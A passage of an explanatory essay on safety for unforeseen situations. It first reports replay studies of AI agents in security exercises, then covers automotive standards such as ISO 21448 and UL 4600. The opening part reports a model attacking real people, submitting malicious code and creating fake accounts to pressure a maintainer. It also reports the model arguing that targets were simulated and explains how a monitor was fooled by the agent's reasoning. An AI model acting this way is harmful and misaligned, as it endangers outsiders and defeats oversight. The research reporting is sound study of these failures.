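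Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Just before it committed to the attack, the technical signs raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. In one replay it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". The plain statement stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

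An agent can have good reason to stop before it is certain that a target is real. If attacking a real organisation is 100 times as bad as solving the exercise is good, the agent should stop once the probability that the target is real exceeds one in 101, the same threshold as for the ambulances and white cars. At one point Mythos 5 estimated this probability at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Uncertainty estimates, like those that researchers build into robots, are of little use if the agent revises them to fit its plan.

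Across all the cases in which Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, the same question led it to stop or scale back only 7% of the time. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and claimed that everything was simulated. Inattention does not explain this well, because the question had just drawn attention to the possible harm.

Other results do suggest that attention matters. A reminder to interact only with systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after reading it.

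The research model's failure came more from lacking a way to stop than from lacking information. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

### The UK replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. In ten of 122 runs of one security exercise, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment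 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI had deliberately connected these models to the internet and, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported, had not told them to avoid it. Mythos 5 still described the people it targeted as simulated "personas". Apparently, a model can behave this way without being falsely told that it is isolated.

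Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer had no connection with the exercise, was not an authorised target, and would suffer real consequences. They tested nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, with 25 runs each. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and a simulator without internet access supplied the responses.

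The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting any run in which it carried out, attempted or prepared for one. With so few runs, the true chance of its stopping could still be as high as 11%, but the clarifications did not have the effect expected if ignorance were the cause.

The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It therefore had the information and could draw the right conclusion, but did not act on it.

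A direct prohibition worked much better than explaining the reasons for it. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs. The clarifications had already covered who the maintainer was and what harm would follow, so the new section mainly added an order.

This is close to knowing and not caring, but the model may sometimes have failed to use what it knew at the right moment. In a wider set of simulated exercises, only 40% of Mythos 5's attacks included any reasoning about real-world harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks.

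They also found "motivated reasoning", which favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a project file intended for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. In 17%, it argued that no real exercise would authorise an attack on an outsider, which assumes that this attack had been authorised. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, whereas honest mistakes would probably have supported both conclusions.

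One of the arguments may reflect real ignorance. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, although its developer released it in June of that year. A model whose training data end earlier may not know what year it is, and telling it the year could correct that.

### Objections to the replays

Both sets of replays began partway through an attack, so the models may partly have been continuing an existing pattern. AISI's edited summary also listed the attack among the next steps, which contradicted the clarifications. That contradiction may help explain why one plain statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment while 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. Anthropic placed its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to a course of action.

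But tests that did not begin in the middle of an attack gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in at most 8% each. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, while several other models, including Claude Opus 5, mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

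A more basic difficulty is that a safe replay has to be a simulation, so the "missing fact" that the target is real is false. A model that detects this can reasonably disregard that supposed fact. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replay for this reason. In the wider tests, that model's reasoning described its results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The problem seems smaller for Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 9% of its replays of the incident.

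Newer models did better, and Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. However, it also showed more awareness that it might be in a test of its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test.

### Why earlier checks gave no warning

According to Anthropic, its pre-release tests for harmful behaviour had never included a security exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The company has since added one. In the new test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The tendency was therefore easy to find once someone had thought to test for it.

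The cause of the tendency is still unknown. AISI's researchers suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic found mild examples of such reasoning in Mythos 5's training, but their share fell from 3.4% of episodes early on to 2.0% late in training, so this evidence only weakly supports the idea. If the researchers are right, more accurate instructions will prevent some incidents but leave the tendency in place.

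Anthropic also checked whether one of its monitors, a second model that reviews records afterward, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it treated the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. It had adopted the error it was supposed to detect, much as Schiaparelli's test bench shared the main simulator's faulty parachute model. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning from the records and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

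## Safety standards for situations nobody foresaw

Anthropic added the missing kind of security exercise to its tests only after its models had broken into real systems. Carmakers have tried to search for such gaps routinely during development, and their safety standards describe how. ISO 26262 covers parts that malfunction, ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even when they work as designed, and UL 4600 covers the argument that a driverless vehicle is safe enough to release.

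### Unsafe without a malfunction

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who follow it list the dangerous things a malfunction could make the car do. They rate each one by how badly it could hurt somebody, how often the car is in a situation where it would be dangerous, and how easily the driver could keep control. A steering motor jamming at motorway speed gets a high rating, so the engineers must take more precautions against it.

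In this scheme, a malfunction is a departure from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the scheme implicitly treats a system as safe if it works exactly as designed. The car in Tempe came close to that. Its sensors worked, but its designers had not provided for jaywalkers, so preventing every malfunction would have left it just as dangerous to the woman crossing the road. The rating also assumes that a driver can take control, which is a problem for driverless cars.

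In *Road vehicles* (2022), the text of ISO 21448, ISO acknowledges that a missing requirement could be called a design fault, but treats it separately because it needs different measures. Engineers can test a steering motor against its specification, but they need another source of knowledge to discover that the specification is incomplete.

### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO published a preliminary version of ISO 21448 in 2019 for driver-assistance systems and the full standard in June 2022 for all levels of automation. The standard, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers incomplete specifications and technical limits, such as a camera that glare can blind. Either weakness can stay hidden until a *triggering condition* exposes it. In the Tempe crash, the triggering condition was a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

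The standard divides scenarios into four areas. The examples here use the delivery robot:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the robot stops at a kerb | Area 2: the robot slides on wet leaves, and its engineers know this |
| Unknown | Area 4: the robot would steer safely around a street musician, though nobody has considered one | Area 3: the robot stays on a drawbridge as it opens |

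Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a report for the US regulator NHTSA, explain how scenarios move between the areas. When engineers discover an unsafe scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. When they change the design or restrict the system's use so that the scenario is no longer dangerous, it moves to area 1. Engineers do not have to look for scenarios in area 4.

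*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Suppose area 3 contains a thousand scenarios that each occur once per billion miles, and one that occurs once per 100,000 miles. If all are equally harmful, the common scenario carries ten times as much risk as the other thousand combined. Engineers who found the thousand but missed the common one would remove almost every scenario from the area but only about a tenth of the risk.

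### The search for unknown scenarios

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) sets out the order of work. Engineers first describe the system and the conditions it is meant for, identify hazards, and decide how much risk is acceptable. They then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and change the design if the risk is too high. Next they test the system in known unsafe scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is acceptable, they release the system, monitor it in use, and return to the first step with anything they discover.

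Becker and colleagues tried the analytical part of this process on an imaginary motorway system that keeps a car in its lane and changes lanes. Without running any tests, they identified 59 potential triggering events from technical limits and another 22 from foreseeable misuse, and proposed 126 countermeasures. Some of their ideas came from the variables in a federal database of fatal crashes. For example, the database records drivers who swerve. A system that follows the car ahead when lane markings are missing could follow it through a swerve, so they suggested checking the lead car's path against nearby landmarks.

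A similar search might have alerted Uber to jaywalkers. But crash records describe what went wrong for human drivers, who do not have the difficulties particular to robotaxis.

Road tests and simulation can also complement each other. If a road test turns up an unfamiliar combination of low sun and wet tarmac, engineers can vary it in a simulator and add a known difficulty, such as another car cutting in, without waiting for all three to occur together on a road.

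### Measuring an area nobody has seen

Becker and colleagues interviewed industry experts, who thought it unlikely that anyone would ever empty area 3 and did not agree on how much testing is enough. The 2019 version of the standard told engineers only to choose a test length and justify it.

The 2022 standard requires engineers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to measure the set of hazardous scenarios. They also reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not produce scenarios that meet the standard's requirements.

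Statistics can partly address situations nobody foresaw. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats categories of traffic scenario like pictures in a set that a collector is trying to complete. It assumes there is one more category that nobody has recorded, with a chosen frequency $p$, and calculates how many scenarios engineers must record to be confident of having every category, including that one.

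For a single category that makes up one scenario in 10,000, the answer is about 30,000 recordings for 95% confidence, by the same $3/n$ rule as for Waymo's mileage. The number rises if there are more unknown categories. To have a 95% chance of recording all of $K$ independent categories that each have frequency $p$, engineers need roughly

$$n = \frac{\ln(K/0.05)}{p}$$

With 100 categories of that frequency, this comes to about 76,000 recordings. Nobody knows $K$, but a hundred times as many categories would require only about two and a half times as many recordings. Frequency matters far more, since categories ten times rarer require ten times as many recordings.

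*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing estimate, which gives the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind. The extended version also counts situations that appear in the data too rarely for engineers to rely on the system in them. This is closer to what engineers need to know, because having a single photograph of a mattress in the data is hardly more useful than having none.

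Both methods require somebody to define the categories first. If "pedestrian crossing" is one category, a few hours of recordings will cover it, and the data will look complete even if it includes no jaywalkers. An unrecorded category may also be safe, so these methods measure unfamiliarity rather than danger. Finding enough of the unknown scenarios may be too expensive when most of them are very rare, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020).

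A cruder indicator needs no estimate of the total. Becker and colleagues distinguish tests run to find new scenarios from tests run to confirm that the system is safe. If the confirming tests keep revealing new unsafe scenarios, the search probably stopped too early or something else is wrong with the validation.

### The safety case in UL 4600

UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, describes its approach as different from that of a traditional UL standard because it centres on a safety case, also called an assurance case. Developers are largely free to choose the tests that support the safety case.

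UL 4600 gives developers long lists of topics to consider, including common pitfalls. Besides injury to people, which is the concern of ISO 26262, it covers harm to animals and damage to property or the environment. Developers must also consider the vehicle's total risk as well as each hazard separately.

A safety case can become false after release, because software, roads and people's habits change. UL 4600 therefore requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements with a threshold that developers attach to particular claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how these are meant to work. For the claim that delivery robots give way to pedestrians, an indicator might be the number of emergency stops within a metre of somebody, with a limit of two per 1,000 crossings. If the robots exceed the limit,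 the developers have to treat the claim as false and find out why.

Emergency stops are a leading indicator because they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, whereas collisions are a lagging indicator. UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. If the risk increases, developers may reduce the vehicles' speed, close some areas to them or take the whole fleet out of service, depending on the size of the increase, while they correct the software, the training data or the safety case.

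An indicator may stay within its limit even though the claim it monitors is false. For example, a robot that fails to detect a pedestrian makes no emergency stop, so worse detection would lower the count of emergency stops. Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators that monitor the first set, including one that would register any loss that occurred without a warning from the indicators attached to the lower-level claims. This would expose a badly chosen indicator only after a loss had occurred.

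### One claim and the doubts about it

Engineers who claim that the delivery robot detects pedestrians in time to stop must first define "in time". The robot stops within half a metre, so they require it to detect a pedestrian at two metres, which leaves a generous margin.

They then need evidence. For such a claim, an early version of UL 4600 required at least the rates at which the system misses real objects and reports objects that are not there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). If the engineers test the robot with 3,000 pedestrians and it misses none, they can state with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000.

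*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) offers a systematic way to question this argument. It borrows a distinction between three things that an argument takes for granted and that can each fail separately here: its context, evidence and inferences.

The context includes the half-metre stopping distance. On wet leaves the loaded robot needs two metres, so the margin disappears even though the detector works as well as before. The evidence depends on how people labelled the test pictures. If they labelled two people carrying a mattress as an object, the robot's mistake counts as a correct answer. The inference extends results from single pictures to whole encounters. Suppose the robot takes ten pictures a second and misses a typical pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses were independent, five in a row would occur once in ten billion sets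 of five. But they aren't independent when two people carry a mattress, because the network makes the same mistake in every picture.

Burton and Herd also rank doubts on a four-level scale adapted from the economist Sheila Dow. The first level is chance in the world itself. The second is statistical confidence, such as the 95% in the test. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what would be relevant. Testing on another 30,000 pedestrians from the same streets would tighten the limit on the miss rate, which reduces only the second kind of doubt. Doubt about the mattress belongs to the third or fourth level.

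They use the term "assurance gap" for the difference between the failure rate engineers estimate and the rate that occurs in use. For pedestrian recognition, they trace part of this gap to the lack of a complete definition of a pedestrian. They suggest detecting every obstacle, human or not, simplifying the environment, and continuing to collect observations after release.

Detecting every obstacle is the most attractive of these, because the robot no longer has to recognise the people behind the mattress as people. But it would have to give way to the mattress too, instead of steering around it, and to parked bicycles, which it might never get past. The engineers could limit the rule to things that move, but then the rule would not cover a person standing still.

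A statistical safety claim can be true even if the robot endangers everyone who carries a mattress. Mattresses are so rare on the robot's route that it can fail to detect every person carrying one and still miss fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. A good argument therefore needs claims about particular kinds of pedestrian as well as the average, which brings back the problem of listing those kinds.

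### Assurance deficits and four strategies

*Managing assurance deficits*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, defines *assurance deficits* as gaps in knowledge about a system and its behaviour. According to the guidance, some will always exist, and engineers can manage the known ones in four ways: change the design or its requirements, restrict how people use the system, gather the missing information, or accept the risk.

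If the robot's engineers realise they measured its stopping distance only on dry paving, they could lower its top speed, keep it indoors when leaves are falling, or measure its braking on wet leaves. They might also accept the risk if the robot is light and slow. The centre suggests that developers begin with tight restrictions and relax them as they learn more. This works well for braking, where the engineers know what they have not measured, but it gives them no way to manage the drawbridge, which nobody has noticed.

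Gansch and Adee propose four broader strategies, modelled on an older scheme for dealing with faults in computers. The examples are again for the robot:

| Strategy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoiding sources of uncertainty | Operating only on a campus whose paths the engineers have walked |
| Removal | Finding and closing gaps, before or after release | Investigating every stop that was longer than expected |
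| Tolerance | Coping with gaps that remain | Adding a radar whose weaknesses differ from the camera's |
| Forecasting | Estimating how much is still unknown | Delaying release while the logs still show many new kinds of situation |

Gansch and Adee recommend prevention first, because it makes the other measures unnecessary where it succeeds. In an open environment, neither prevention nor removal can be enough, so the system also needs tolerance. But they concede that tolerance does little against ontological uncertainty, where the model lacks a variable. On the drawbridge, the camera and the radar could both measure the rising pavement correctly, and the robot would still have no rule for it. Gansch and Adee consider observation in the field better suited to such gaps.

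### An argument with its authors' blind spots

All these methods depend on people who may not know what they are missing. A system's designers usually write its safety case, so a situation missing from the design is likely to be missing from the safety case too. Koopman and Widen add that UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define what "safe" means.

Koopman and Widen list robotaxi incidents that fit poorly into safety definitions based on crashes. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. A robotaxi that cannot determine what to do often stops, which lowers its own risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. None of the 74 cases definitely harmed anyone, so they could all have occurred without contradicting a safety case that counted only injuries. In another incident, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown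 into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable event. Koopman and Widen reject that excuse because a driver who has just hit somebody should find out where that person is before moving.

Independent review is one reply to the criticism. Burton and Herd agree that complete ignorance cannot be resolved from within and requires the perspective of outsiders with different knowledge. JPL's simulation of Schiaparelli's parachute shows how much outsiders can add. The prompts in UL 4600 also supply outside knowledge, at lower cost, by putting other people's experience in writing. Reviewers help less if they check only the argument, because they may confirm that every step follows without thinking of a situation it omits, such as a drawbridge.

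Another reply is to operate in a narrower domain. Burton and Herd consider this essential for complex systems that use machine learning, and it reduces the number of situations that designers have to foresee. But a driverless car also has to notice when it has left the domain, and respond safely if something unforeseen forces it out. Designers may also omit a relevant condition from the domain's description. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that were stranded on a street after a concert elsewhere overloaded the mobile phone network, a condition that a domain defined by roads, weather and speed would not have excluded.

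The third reply is to revise the argument after release. Only this reply can reveal a gap that neither the designers nor the reviewers could imagine, but somebody has to encounter the gap first. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge that the response may come too late, and that the time available depends on the size of the fleet.

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs once per million miles and engineers need 50 days to correct the software. In that time, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would encounter the situation about once, and a fleet of 4,000 would encounter it about 40 times. The larger fleet discovers the problem sooner, but its operator has to restrict the cars while the engineers work. A developer who plans to learn from experience should therefore start with few cars and decide in advance which events would require removing them from the road.

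The criticism is strongest against a safety case that developers write once, shortly before release. It is weaker when outsiders challenge the safety case early and operators keep checking it against experience with the system. Even then, the first people to encounter an unforeseen situation bear some of the risk.

### Standards and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Burton has both helped to write the standards and criticised their use. He is a convenor of the ISO working group on safety and AI for road vehicles, according to the University of York's *Professor Simon Burton*. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) write that gaps in assurance must close before autonomous AI systems reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose combining several extensions to existing methods,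 which they think "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue that more of the blame lies with the open world, because engineers cannot foresee every situation on a public road, whatever kind of software they use. Neural networks add their own difficulties, such as sensitivity to small changes in the input. The Tempe crash supports the paper's main point, because people had designed the list of pedestrian goals and the rule that discarded an object's history.

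They also criticise ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles. It starts from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and gives little guidance on connecting them to the requirements for an AI component. If the vehicle's requirements omit jaywalkers, a team could follow the specification carefully and still train a network for the wrong task.

The main standards have changed little since 2023. In June 2026, ISO still listed the first edition of ISO 21448 as the published version, and the third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the most recent.

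ISO 26262 and UL 4600 are voluntary, but standards can have legal force indirectly. Nolte and colleagues note that product laws typically require development to follow the state of the art, which can include standards. Birkemeyer and colleagues report that United Nations Regulation R157 on automated driving requires scenario-based testing.

Differing definitions of AI cause difficulties for companies that have to satisfy several rules at once. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system so broadly that, in Nolte and colleagues' reading, a sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules could qualify. ISO/PAS 8800, the technical specification for automotive AI safety, excludes systems that merely follow predefined rules. A hand-written driving planner could therefore count as AI under the law but fall outside the specification.

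In the United States, NHTSA enforces vehicle standards that consist mostly of tests for specific features of conventional cars. It can also demand a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen explain that the agency usually identifies such a defect from a pattern of harmful events. It therefore normally responds to an unforeseen situation after that situation has occurred more than once.
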